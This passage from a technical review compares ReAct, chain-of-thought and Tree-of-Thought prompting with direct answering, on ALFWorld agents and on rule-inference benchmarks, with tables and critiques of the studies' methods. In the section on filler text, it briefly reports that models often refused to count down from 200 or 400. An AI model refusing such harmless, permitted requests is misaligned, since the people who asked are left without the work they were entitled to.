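In two papers, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati challenged the idea that the thoughts explain these gains. For *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), they changed the ALFWorld demonstrations in a dozen ways without changing the game. The extended version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds an actions-only baseline and a test on WebShop.

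They made the following changes to the thoughts in the demonstrations:

- **Place.** They moved all the guidance into one thought at the start. A second version also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases like "the object".
- **Order.** They reversed the sentences within each thought, so "Now I find a spraybottle. Next, I need to take it" began with the need to take it.
- **Content.** In the placebo version, the guidance became general encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another version, the demonstrations contained failed actions instead of advice about what to do next. A third version followed each failed action with an explanation, such as not having the spray bottle.

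They also varied how closely the demonstrations resembled the task. The table gives the 2025 paper's success rates as percentages. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All guidance at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
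| The same, without names | 41 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo text | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Different goal location, pointless repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
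| One of two from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Putting all the guidance at the start helped three of the four models, which is strong evidence that thoughts do not have to alternate with actions in ALFWorld. The game may be unusually suited to upfront guidance, because its rules don't change and a general plan (find the object, take it, put it down) works throughout. A plan for the Colorado question would be harder to write in advance.

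The placebo results do not clearly support Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the thoughts has little influence on performance. Placebo text cut Claude 3 Opus's success rate from 56.6% to 30%. With 60 games, the margin of error on each score is about 12 or 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The smaller differences for GPT-4 could easily be chance. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, the size of the effect depends on the version of the paper. The original ReAct prompt scores 44.7% in the 2024 version, only 3.7 points above placebo, and 50.7% in the 2025 version.

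The choice of demonstrations had the largest effects. When both demonstrations came from another type of task, no model succeeded in more than 6.6% of games. Models did worse even when the demonstrations included all the commands they needed, so unfamiliar commands may be only part of the explanation. For example, Verma and colleagues used heating tasks, which include picking something up and putting it somewhere, as demonstrations for simple placing tasks. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 18% to 0%. When it had to place two objects but the demonstrations showed placing only one, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

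Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and imitating the examples rather than reasoning about them. The results fit that explanation, at least for these models, although Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Instruct coped with synonyms such as "oven" for "microwave", so they were not simply copying words. This matters for rule inference because a demonstration is useful there only if the model picks out what is general in it.

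These experiments did not change the observations that the environment returned, so a model given placebo thoughts still received information about what was in each cupboard and whether a command had failed. The results therefore cast doubt on the value of the written reasoning in ReAct, but the experiments did not test the value of the observations.

### Later comparisons

Models' difficulty producing valid commands complicates the 2025 results. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every prompt because it surrounded its commands with explanations that the game could not read. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser, so that every model faced the same conditions. On WebShop, no model succeeded on more than 8% of requests with any prompt, which leaves little room for comparison.

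Two later studies by other researchers compared ReAct with an actions-only agent on the same 134 ALFWorld games, and GPT-4o did well in both. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) found that thoughts clearly helped, while *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026), which used its own implementation, found almost no benefit.

| Model | Kim: actions only | Kim: ReAct | Jung: actions only | Jung: ReAct |
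|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 28.4% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | – | – |

The differences in Jung and Jung are two or three games out of 134. The two studies' results are more consistent on ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out simple science experiments in text. Adding thoughts raised every model's success rate in both studies, with GPT-4o-mini's rising from 20.9% to 40.8% in Jung and Jung's runs. *SkillGen* (2025) also found that thoughts helped GPT-4o-mini make more progress on ScienceWorld, though each decision then took two model calls instead of one. On Jericho, a set of 20 older text adventures, Jung and Jung's results were mixed. With thoughts, GPT-4o won one more game and each of the other two models won one fewer.

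Kim and colleagues also looked at how a thought affects the next action. They measured the entropy of the model's choice,

H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c),

which is high when the probability is spread over many actions and low when one action dominates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. So thoughts make the model commit to an action, for better or worse. They solved some games that the actions-only agent lost and lost some that it won. In one, the agent was looking for a bar of soap and had already found only a soap bottle in a cabinet. Its next thought sent it back to the same cabinet, and it got stuck in a loop.

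Kim and colleagues then had the model describe its current state in relation to the goal instead of planning its next action. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld from 85.1% to 93.3%, and Jung and Jung's rerun found a similar rise, from 80.6% to 89.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the original rise was from 29.1% to 60.5%, but the rerun found a gain of only about 6 points. These results are further evidence that the content of the thoughts matters.

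These studies suggest that thoughts usually help somewhat in interactive tasks, but how much depends heavily on the model, the task and the implementation. The 26-point gap that Yao and colleagues found on ALFWorld was not typical of later results. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 70.0% without thoughts and 26.7% with them.

### The loop in trained agents

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats ReAct as the starting point for a family of prompting methods. Reflexion has the agent write a critique of a failed attempt and use it in the next one. LATS combines the ReAct loop with tree search, so the branches contain real actions and observations as well as thoughts.

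The basic loop has also become a standard way to run agents. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes how it works with reasoning models. At each step, the model reads the accumulated context, writes its reasoning and issues one or more tool calls. The environment runs them and adds the results to the next input. *Second Thought* (2026) has the agent keep reasoning while it waits for those results, to use the waiting time.

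Some developers now build this alternation into the model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that alternates between reasoning and tool calls and keeps all its earlier reasoning in the context for later turns, as in the original formalism, where c_{t+1} contains c_t and the new thought. Yao and colleagues had already seen signs that training might suit the method better than prompting. With the smaller 8B and 62B versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting gave the worst HotpotQA results of the four methods they compared. After these models were trained on 3,000 successful ReAct traces, ReAct gave the best results, and the trained 62B model beat the 540B model with every prompting method.

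A model trained in this way hardly needs demonstrations of putting thoughts before actions. Instructions about what to consider at each step might still help, as they did for GPT-4o. But the prompt comparisons above are weak evidence about current agents, because they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, none of which writes long reasoning by default.

The ReAct loop remains competitive with more elaborate planning. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026), a ReAct agent completed 45% of household robot tasks, while two systems with explicit planners completed 32% and 33%. This comparison does not separate the effect of the agent's thoughts from the effect of the feedback from its actions.

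### What the loop needs in order to infer a rule

In ALFWorld, the model gets a response from the game after every command, and in HotpotQA, it gets search results from Wikipedia. A rule-inference task with a fixed set of demonstrations provides no such feedback, so running ReAct on it requires adding a component that can respond to the model.

One option is a program interpreter, which can run a proposed rule on the demonstrations and return the outputs. This exposes rules that fail, but it cannot distinguish between rules that fit every demonstration, such as "everything after the first 0" and "everything after the first number below 10" in the list puzzle.

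Separating those two requires an environment that can apply the hidden rule to new inputs. The model's action could then be to submit an input on which its candidate rules disagree, and the observation would rule out at least one of them. Experiments in which a model chooses its own tests provide this kind of feedback.

In a single-prompt version of ReAct, the model writes the observation itself, so it can simply confirm its current guess at the rule. Something similar happened when the search for About Time returned nothing and the model supplied the missing information from memory. In that case, the model could draw on real facts from its training, which is also why chain-of-thought could answer 29.4% of the HotpotQA questions without any search. But when an experimenter has just chosen a rule, the model's only evidence about it is the demonstrations, and an invented observation adds nothing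 to that evidence.

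## Direct answers against chain-of-thought, ReAct and Tree-of-Thought prompts

Most of the evidence on how these prompts affect rule inference comes from one study. Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on 8,594 questions from nine datasets and found that direct answering did better than chain-of-thought prompting and single-prompt versions of ReAct and Tree of Thoughts.

The models ranged in size from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newest model dates from early 2025. All ran at temperature zero, so each always wrote its most probable next token. ARC's grids were too long for the two Gemma 2 models, which left 142 combinations of model and dataset and about 543,000 answers.

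### The scores

On average, direct answering beat chain-of-thought by 5.10 percentage points, ReAct by 8.02 and Tree-of-Thought by 9.64. In relative terms, it got 20%, 36% and 47% more answers right. The average scores can be calculated from these figures. Since 5.10 points is 20.42% of the chain-of-thought score, that score is 5.10 ÷ 0.2042, or about 25%, and the direct answering score is about 30%. The same calculation gives about 22% for ReAct and 20% for Tree-of-Thought.

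The table averages the individual models' scores on each dataset.

| Dataset | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct prompt | Tree-of-Thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 10.0% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| MiniARC | 17.1% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| 1D-ARC | 41.3% | 34.9% | 28.5% | 27.9% |
| RAVEN | 16.9% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| List Functions | 44.3% | 38.3% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| SCAN | 62.8% | 60.0% | 57.4% | 51.3% |
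| MiniSCAN | 20.9% | 17.2% | 15.7% | 15.4% |
| COGS | 19.7% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| SALT | 37.7% | 34.2% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| Average | 30.1% | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

Direct answering came first and chain-of-thought second on every dataset. The average gives each dataset equal weight, so the 149 MiniARC puzzles count as much as the 1,259 RAVEN questions. Weighting every question equally leaves direct answering 5.1 points ahead of chain-of-thought.

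The last two averages differ slightly from the published ones, apparently because two scores were swapped. The study's code repository, HKUST-KnowComp's *CoT-ICL-Eval*, lists RAVEN scores of 3.09% for ReAct and 5.80% for Tree-of-Thought, but the 16 individual scores average 5.80% for ReAct and 3.09% for Tree-of-Thought. The published averages match the swapped figures. With the scores corrected, direct answering leads ReAct by about 7.7 points and Tree-of-Thought by about 9.9.

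Every prompt scores low. Even direct answering fails nine out of ten ARC questions, so the study shows which prompt hurts performance least on hard problems but does not identify a good way to solve them.

### What the prompts told the models to do

All four prompts asked for the reply as a JSON object, a format in which each piece of the reply has a named field.

| Prompt | Instruction | Fields in the reply |
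|---|---|---|
| Direct | Give the final answer "without any explanation" | answer |
| Chain-of-thought | First reason, then give the final answer | reasoning, answer |
| ReAct | Follow a sequence of Thought, Action and Observation, repeated "zero or more times", then write "I now know the final answer" | process, answer |
| Tree-of-Thought | Imagine three experts who each write one step, share it and go on to the next; any expert who is wrong leaves | discussion, answer |

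The ReAct template came from the developers of the Qwen models. As used here, it named no tool and listed no permitted actions. Its sequence of steps could repeat zero times, so a model could skip them and go straight to a final answer.

Hulbert's Tree-of-Thought prompt leaves out most of what makes the method a search. It doesn't score partial solutions or fix how many to keep. Pruning happens only when an expert leaves, and the prompt gives no way to return to an abandoned step. The experts also read each other's steps as they go. In the search Yao and colleagues designed, the model extends each branch without seeing the others, so a mistake in one doesn't spread to the rest.

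The short replies confirm that little searching went on. Tree-of-Thought replies averaged 602 tokens, against 454 for ReAct and 359 for chain-of-thought. The real Tree-of-Thought search generated about 5,500 tokens per Game of 24 puzzle, though that is a different task. On MiniARC, the experts' whole discussion, including the answer, averaged only 233 tokens, compared with 420 for a chain-of-thought reply.

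Zheng and colleagues chose single-prompt versions to keep the comparison fair, so the scores are evidence about those versions and not about the full frameworks.

A smaller complication is that the guidance for ReAct and Tree-of-Thought came before the question, while the instructions for direct answering and chain-of-thought came after it. The study tested only one wording and one position for each method, so the position or phrasing of the guidance could explain part of the gap between chain-of-thought and the two more elaborate prompts.

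### Symbols, text and extra demonstrations

The gap was widest on the symbolic tasks (the three ARC datasets and RAVEN). Zheng and colleagues put direct answering's advantage over chain-of-thought at 41.88% on these and at 10.42% on the textual tasks (SCAN, MiniSCAN, COGS and SALT). However, they calculated the symbolic figure relative to the chain-of-thought score and the textual figure relative to the direct score. Relative to the chain-of-thought score, the textual advantage is 11.6%.

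The contrast is much smaller in percentage points. Chain-of-thought lowered scores by 6.3 points on symbolic tasks and 3.7 on textual ones. The relative figures differ more partly because symbolic scores are low to begin with. Another reason is RAVEN, where scores fell by 9.6 points, more than on any other dataset. Without RAVEN, the symbolic drop is 5.2 points. On List Functions, the main numerical dataset, the drop was 6.0 points. Chain-of-thought therefore did somewhat less harm on textual tasks, but the evidence for a sharp divide between symbolic and textual tasks is weak.

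The number of demonstrations also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues increased it from 3 to 15 on COGS and List Functions, the gap between direct answering and chain-of-thought widened. Apparently the models made better use of the extra examples when they answered directly. This is surprising because additional demonstrations rule out wrong rules, which should help a model that is explicitly searching for the right one. However, the experiments covered only two datasets, and 15 demonstrations is still a small number.

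Larger models scored higher overall, and Zheng and colleagues describe the limitations of written reasoning as more pronounced in small models. This is true only in relative terms. Averaged over the nine datasets, chain-of-thought lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.9 points and that of Llama-3.1-405B by 4.7 points. Because the small model started from a much lower score, it lost almost a third of its correct answers, while the large model lost about a ninth.

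With the Tree-of-Thought prompt, Llama-3.1-405B lost 16.5 points, more than the 8.2 points Llama-3.1-8B lost. On List Functions, the 405B model fell from 50.4% to 19.7%, well below the 38.4% that the 70B model scored with the same prompt.

### Where written reasoning helped

Chain-of-thought beat direct answering in 16 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset, ReAct did so in 17, and Tree-of-Thought in 11. About two-thirds of these 44 cases were on textual tasks, and none were on MiniARC, RAVEN or COGS.

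Many of them mean very little. Mistral-7B accounts for nine, all on datasets where it got less than half a percent of answers right directly, and its largest gain was 1.2 points. Others are too large to dismiss as chance:

- GPT-4o-mini gained 6.4 points on SCAN with chain-of-thought and 6.2 with ReAct.
- GPT-3.5 rose from 8.7% to 15.3% on 1D-ARC with ReAct.
- Qwen2.5-72B rose from 35.3% to 43.5% on SALT with the Tree-of-Thought prompt, the largest gain in the study.

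All three forms of written reasoning improved Qwen2.5-72B's score on SALT. ReAct added 3.1 points, chain-of-thought 4.2 and the experts prompt 8.25, which is about four times the standard error with 1,200 questions. But the model's direct score was oddly low. Llama-3.1-70B scored 48.3% when answering directly, though it did worse than Qwen2.5-72B on most of the other datasets. The experts prompt may therefore have compensated for a weakness specific to Qwen2.5-72B's direct answers. The prompt did not help the model in general, since it lowered the model's score by 15.3 points on 1D-ARC and 18.8 on RAVEN.

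Two other exceptions were the highest scores any combination of model and prompt got on their datasets. With chain-of-thought, DeepSeek-V3 got 58.3% on List Functions and Llama-3.1-405B got 59.7% on SALT. On the remaining seven datasets, the top score came from direct answering.

The average effect is clear, but it may not hold for a particular model and kind of rule, so users would need to test both prompts on their own case.

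### Scores near zero

A few results are so bad that poor reasoning is unlikely to explain them. Mistral Small 3, which has 24 billion parameters, solved 47.5% of the 901 puzzles in 1D-ARC with direct answering, 32.7% with chain-of-thought and 29.7% with the Tree-of-Thought prompt. It solved none with ReAct, although even the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 11 that way.

It would be remarkable if Mistral Small 3 reasoned badly enough to fail all of the roughly 428 puzzles it could solve directly. Many 1D-ARC puzzles are simple, and a model can sometimes reach the right answer despite a confused rationale, as Llama-3.1-405B did on the list puzzle. Mistral Small 3 also scored 36.0% with the ReAct template on List Functions, only 5.8 points below its direct score.

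Qwen2.5-72B shows a similar pattern.

| Dataset | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC | 23.5% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 1D-ARC | 51.7% | 48.2% | 13.3% |
| List Functions | 49.3% | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| SCAN | 88.1% | 88.6% | 89.5% |

With the ReAct template, the model's MiniARC score fell sharply, to the equivalent of one correct puzzle out of 149. This is hard to reconcile with its SCAN results, where it scored best with the same template.

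A likelier explanation is that the marking program couldn't read many of the answers. This is an inference, because the study's tables give accuracy and length but no count of unreadable replies. The ReAct prompt asks for the answer in two formats. Its template ends with a line headed "Final Answer", and a separate instruction asks for a JSON object with its own answer field. A model that followed only the template would get no credit for a correct grid. Grids may have been especially likely to be misread, since a model can write one as nested lists, rows of digits or a block of text.

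Formatting failures can be this severe. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked one large Qwen model to put its answers to school mathematics problems in a box. When the prompt asked for an answer alone, the model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies. A strict marking program would count all of these as wrong, even if the answer was correct. Ariel and colleagues used a more lenient program for this model to separate formatting errors from wrong answers.

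Formatting errors could have lowered the other reasoning scores too. All three reasoning prompts required a model to write paragraphs of text inside a JSON field before the answer, which gave it more chances to break the format than a direct answer did. Some chain-of-thought scores on RAVEN look suspicious, such as Gemma 2 27B's fall from 16.6% to 1.1%.

However, the extreme cases account for only a small part of the overall differences. If Mistral Small 3 and Qwen2.5-72B had done as well with ReAct as with chain-of-thought on the three ARC datasets, ReAct's overall average would have been about 0.7 points higher, still some 7 points below direct answering. Leaving out RAVEN reduces the gap between direct answering and chain-of-thought from 5.1 points to 4.5. Unreadable answers would have to be common across most models and datasets to explain the whole difference.

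### Do "direct" answers contain reasoning?

The comparison also depends on whether the models answered directly. Ariel and colleagues found that models often work through a problem in writing even when the prompt asks for only the answer. They distinguish two baselines. In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for the final answer without working, but the experimenter does not restrict the reply. In the forced baseline, the experimenter writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

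They tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics benchmarks, and BIG-Bench Hard contains logic and language tasks. To avoid depending on one phrasing, they ran every condition with 24 randomly chosen prompt templates.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested answers longer than 16 tokens | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| Share of those with a reasoning step | 63% | 68% | 44% |
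| Pairs of models that swapped order when the baseline changed | 20% | 21% | 18% |

The last row compares pairs of models by how much they gain from chain-of-thought. For about one pair in five, which model gained more depended on the baseline. At most 1% of the short answers contained a reasoning step.

The hidden reasoning raised accuracy. On MATH-500, the long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On those same questions, the models scored only 17.7% when forced to answer at once, and 46.9% when prompted to use chain-of-thought. Stricter instructions only partly prevented this reasoning. When told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still answered a third of the GSM8K questions at length.

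Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its thinking mode off, was the most accurate model in the study. It gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions it received. Chain-of-thought appeared to raise its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline, but by 16.0 points over the forced baseline.

Ariel and colleagues also examined 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning. The study by Zheng and colleagues is not on the list (the "Zheng et al." there is a 2024 paper about giving models personas), but its direct prompt belongs with the 16 because they asked for an answer without explanation and did nothing to enforce this.

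#### How far the problem applies

The length of the direct answers is the obvious thing to check. Zheng and colleagues don't list it alongside the scores, but their comparison with reasoning models makes an estimate possible. That comparison uses a cost in which a token of the prompt counts a quarter as much as a token of output. On MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, direct answers from four large models cost 197 on average. Three reasoning models averaged 2,414 and used about 40 times as many output tokens. If the prompts contain C tokens and a direct answer contains d, then

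0.25C + d = 197 and 0.25C + 40d = 2,414.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 39d = 2,217, so d is about 57 tokens.

The 57 tokens leave little room for reasoning because they also have to cover the JSON wrapper and the answer, which is a 5 × 5 grid in MiniARC and a formal representation of a sentence in COGS. With chain-of-thought, the same four models averaged about 447 tokens on these datasets. The estimate is rough because the factor of 40 is rounded, and a few replies may be much longer than the average. It also covers only large models and three of the nine datasets.

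The demonstrations are another reason to expect little hidden reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved GSM8K questions, with answers but no working, before the real question, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Every question in the rule-inference study came with at least two demonstrations of this kind, each showing an output immediately after its input.

Even if some of the direct answers did contain reasoning, this would probably have made the harm from chain-of-thought look smaller than it was. Ariel and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple formula. If w is the share of requested answers that are long, C is the accuracy with chain-of-thought and F the accuracy with forced answers, then

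gain measured against the requested baseline ≈ (1 − w)(C − F).

If some supposedly direct answers involve hidden reasoning, comparing them with chain-of-thought answers understates both the benefit of reasoning in mathematics and the loss in rule inference, by the same factor. For example, if 10% of the direct answers involved hidden reasoning, a measured loss of 5.1 points would correspond to a true loss of about 5.7.

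The formula assumes that long answers do as well as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as well as forced answers. This was roughly right for mathematics, but the correction failed on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names and length is a poor sign of reasoning. Nobody has tested it on rule inference. Still, if reasoning lowers the score, hidden reasoning in the direct answers is unlikely to create an advantage for direct answering. The baseline problem matters more for comparisons between models, such as the claim that scores fall more for small models.

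### Newer models and nearby tasks

No published study appears to have repeated the four-prompt comparison on models released after early 2025. The existing evidence comes from older models or related tasks.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two of the small models on 25 other tasks and found the opposite.

| Model | Nine rule-inference datasets: direct | Chain-of-thought | 25 other tasks: direct | Chain-of-thought |
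|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 10.6% | 46% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8% | 11.7% | 52% | 77% |

Both small models gained more than 20 points from chain-of-thought elsewhere, so the losses on rule inference were not simply due to small models being bad at it. Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that the text of the reasoning wasn't strictly necessary for those gains. They adjusted each model's internal state once, before it began to write, in a direction calculated separately for each question. With the direct prompt, the models then reached 85% and 86% accuracy using a tenth as many tokens. The method isn't a practical alternative to prompting, because calculating the direction requires knowing which internal states lead to the right answer.

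Other researchers have found that written reasoning can hurt when a model has to work out a rule. Jin et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this for games with hidden rules. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which chain-of-thought lowered performance on inferring an artificial grammar and on learning rules with exceptions. Liu and colleagues chose such tasks because psychologists had found that people do worse on them when they think aloud. According to the list in Ariel and colleagues, stronger models lost more than Llama-3.1-8B on the grammar task, which is some evidence that the problem won't disappear as models improve. But the baseline in that comparison, too, was only a prompt for a direct answer.

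Chain-of-thought can also lower accuracy on tasks other than rule inference. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compares it with direct answering on questions about images. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on locating objects and by 4.8 on counting them. These losses are close to the 5.1-point average for rule inference, although the tasks have little in common with inferring a rule from pairs of lists.

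Repeating the original comparison would take more care now than in 2025. Ariel and colleagues point out that the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off. For those models, the instruction "without any explanation" would only control what the model writes after it has reasoned.

Researchers could still make the comparison with open-weight models, and with commercial ones like Qwen4-Max that let users both turn off thinking and write the opening of the reply. They would have to adapt the forced baseline, because a 16-token limit would cut off most grids. They could write the opening of the grid into the reply and stop the model as soon as it closes the last bracket. They would also need to report how many answers the marking program could not read, particularly for the ReAct prompt.

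## Experiments on why written reasoning lowers accuracy

Chain-of-thought could hurt rule inference because the rationale separates the answer from the examples, the model writes down the wrong rule, or it applies the right rule badly. To explain the five-point average loss, Zheng and colleagues tested all three possibilities on six models.

### Distance between the examples and the answer

With direct answering, the prompt and reply form one continuous series of inputs and outputs, which a rationale interrupts. To test whether the interruption alone lowers accuracy, Zheng and colleagues had the models write text containing no reasoning, then answer. The models recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. This put roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens between the examples and the answer, compared with 150 to 500 for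 a typical rationale.

Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. The only exception was the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count from 200 or 400. Refusals add little text, so this exception is compatible with the distance explanation. But on MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after reciting or counting than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer than a rationale. Distance therefore cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, and something about the reasoning itself must also lower it.

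In the frontloading experiment, Zheng and colleagues collected each model's rationale, put it before the demonstrations so that it no longer separated them from the answer, and asked the same model for a direct answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought but lower than with plain direct answering, so models were still less accurate after reading their own rationales.

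The improvement is harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini edited the rationales before they were moved, removing any answer they had reached. In ordinary chain-of-thought, a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong list still has that list in its context and will probably repeat it, whereas the frontloaded version left the list out. Placing the same edited rationale after the demonstrations would have separated the effects of position and editing.

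The main results allow a rough check on distance. On eight of the nine datasets, the longer the average rationale, the larger the loss from chain-of-thought, from 2.8 points at 135 tokens on SCAN to nearly 10 points at 435 tokens on RAVEN. ARC is the exception, with a loss of 2.5 points at 914 tokens, but direct answering got only 10% right there, so accuracy could not fall much further. However, some datasets may lead to both longer rationales and worse reasoning. Models that wrote more did not always lose more on the same dataset. On RAVEN, GPT-4o averaged 427 tokens and lost 11.9 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 719 tokens and lost 3.6.

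Results from reasoning models are also evidence against distance as the main cause. On MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% with direct answering and 12.8% with chain-of-thought. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size, wrote several times as much as DeepSeek-V3 with chain-of-thought and scored 26.8%. Its better reasoning apparently made up for the extra distance. However, two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, scored only 13.5% and 18.7%.

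### Inferring a rule and applying it, scored apart

Zheng and colleagues then tested the two stages of reasoning separately, on List Functions and MiniSCAN. In the inference stage, the model saw the demonstrations and was asked to state the rule. In the application stage, it received the correct rule and a new input, without any demonstrations, and was asked for the output. Both prompts asked for written reasoning.

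The models were consistently worse at inferring rules than at applying them. Some of that gap may come from the scoring on List Functions, where a proposed function had to give the right output for every available input, while a model applying the true rule needed only one correct output. Still, the result agrees with *MatheMagic*, which looked at the rules models gave in their explanations of altered arithmetic. Models more often proposed a rule that reproduced the examples than identified the true one.

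If chain-of-thought consisted only of these two stages, a model would need to succeed at both to answer correctly, except by luck. On List Functions, as expected, both stages succeeded about as often as chain-of-thought gave the right answer. On MiniSCAN, both stages succeeded on only 5.32% of questions, but chain-of-thought answered 16.65% correctly. At least two-thirds of its correct answers therefore came on questions where the model had failed at one or both stages.

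### Right answers after wrong rules

The list puzzle, whose rule is "everything after the first 0", shows how this can happen. Llama-3.1-405B's wrong function keeps each number that follows a larger one. The table shows this function applied to the test input, [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93].

| Numbers compared | What the function does | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 91 | Keeps nothing, because 91 is larger | [ ] |
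| 91, 89 | Keeps 89 | [89] |
| 89, 21 | Keeps 21 | [89, 21] |
| 21, 0 | Skips the 0 and keeps the number after it | [89, 21, 53] |
| 53, 40 | Keeps 40 | [89, 21, 53, 40] |
| 40, 93 | Keeps nothing, because 93 is larger | [89, 21, 53, 40] |

The model's answer, [53, 40, 93], was correct but did not match the function in its rationale, which leaves out 93 and keeps 89 and 21. Applying that wrong rule carelessly would be very unlikely to produce exactly the right list, so the model must have used the demonstrations in a way its rationale does not describe.

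A second case, from MiniSCAN, is weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-72B had to translate "throds zoully throds thrioks throds glaently". It correctly inferred that "throds" means "gloiark", but incorrectly inferred that "thrioks" means "flauw", when it is an instruction to swap the words on either side. Under these rules the answer should have included "flauw", but the model wrote only "gloiark" several times, which was correct. Since "throds" is the only word in the input that translates into another word, swapping doesn't change the answer, so a model could get this question right without having the right rule for "thrioks".

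### An implicit process that rescues the explicit one

Zheng and colleagues explain such cases with what they call an explicit-implicit duality. With chain-of-thought, the answer depends partly on the model's written reasoning and partly on an unwritten process like the one behind direct answers. The written reasoning is often wrong and leads to wrong answers. The unwritten process often corrects these errors, but the rationale weakens it by putting more text between the prompt and the answer. On this account, direct answering does better because it relies on the unwritten process alone.

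To test this, the researchers took the questions that each model got right with chain-of-thought and checked whether the model had stated the correct rule when asked for it, and whether it had also answered correctly without reasoning. Cases with a wrong rule and a right direct answer were 7.5 times as common as cases with a right rule and a wrong direct answer on List Functions, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. The researchers conclude that the implicit process contributes much more to the successes of chain-of-thought than the explicit one.

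The ratios are weaker evidence than they look. A correct direct answer shows that the model can solve the question without writing anything, but not that it used the same process when it wrote a rationale first. The ratio is also above one whenever direct answers are right more often than stated rules. Suppose that, out of 100 correct chain-of-thought answers, the model also answers 60 correctly without reasoning and states the right rule for 20. If these successes are unrelated, about 48 cases will have a right direct answer and a wrong rule, and about 8 will have the reverse, giving a six-fold ratio even if neither process rescued any answers. Another 32 cases would have neither a right rule nor a right direct answer, and the classification has no category for them.

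The test of the explicit process is also indirect. Zheng and colleagues asked for the rule in a separate prompt, so it may differ from the rule in the rationale that led to the answer. And a rule can be wrong in general but give the right answer to a particular question, like "everything after the first number below 10" in the list puzzle. A model that wrote down this rule and followed it would count as an explicit failure. If its direct answer was also right, it would also count as an implicit rescue.

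A stricter test would be to run the rule stated in the rationale on the test input, as in the trace above. Only answers that contradict the model's own rule would need another explanation. Researchers could also study the model's internal states. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied states from the middle of a chain of thought into the direct prompt and checked whether the model then answered correctly. A simple classifier could distinguish the states that led to a correct answer from those that did not. They used other kinds of task, but the same method could show whether the correct answer to a list puzzle is already available before the model writes any rule, or while it is writing a wrong one.

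### Next-token probabilities against stated answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can see directly what it would answer without reasoning first. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) compared these probabilities with the answers GPT-4o gave after reasoning.

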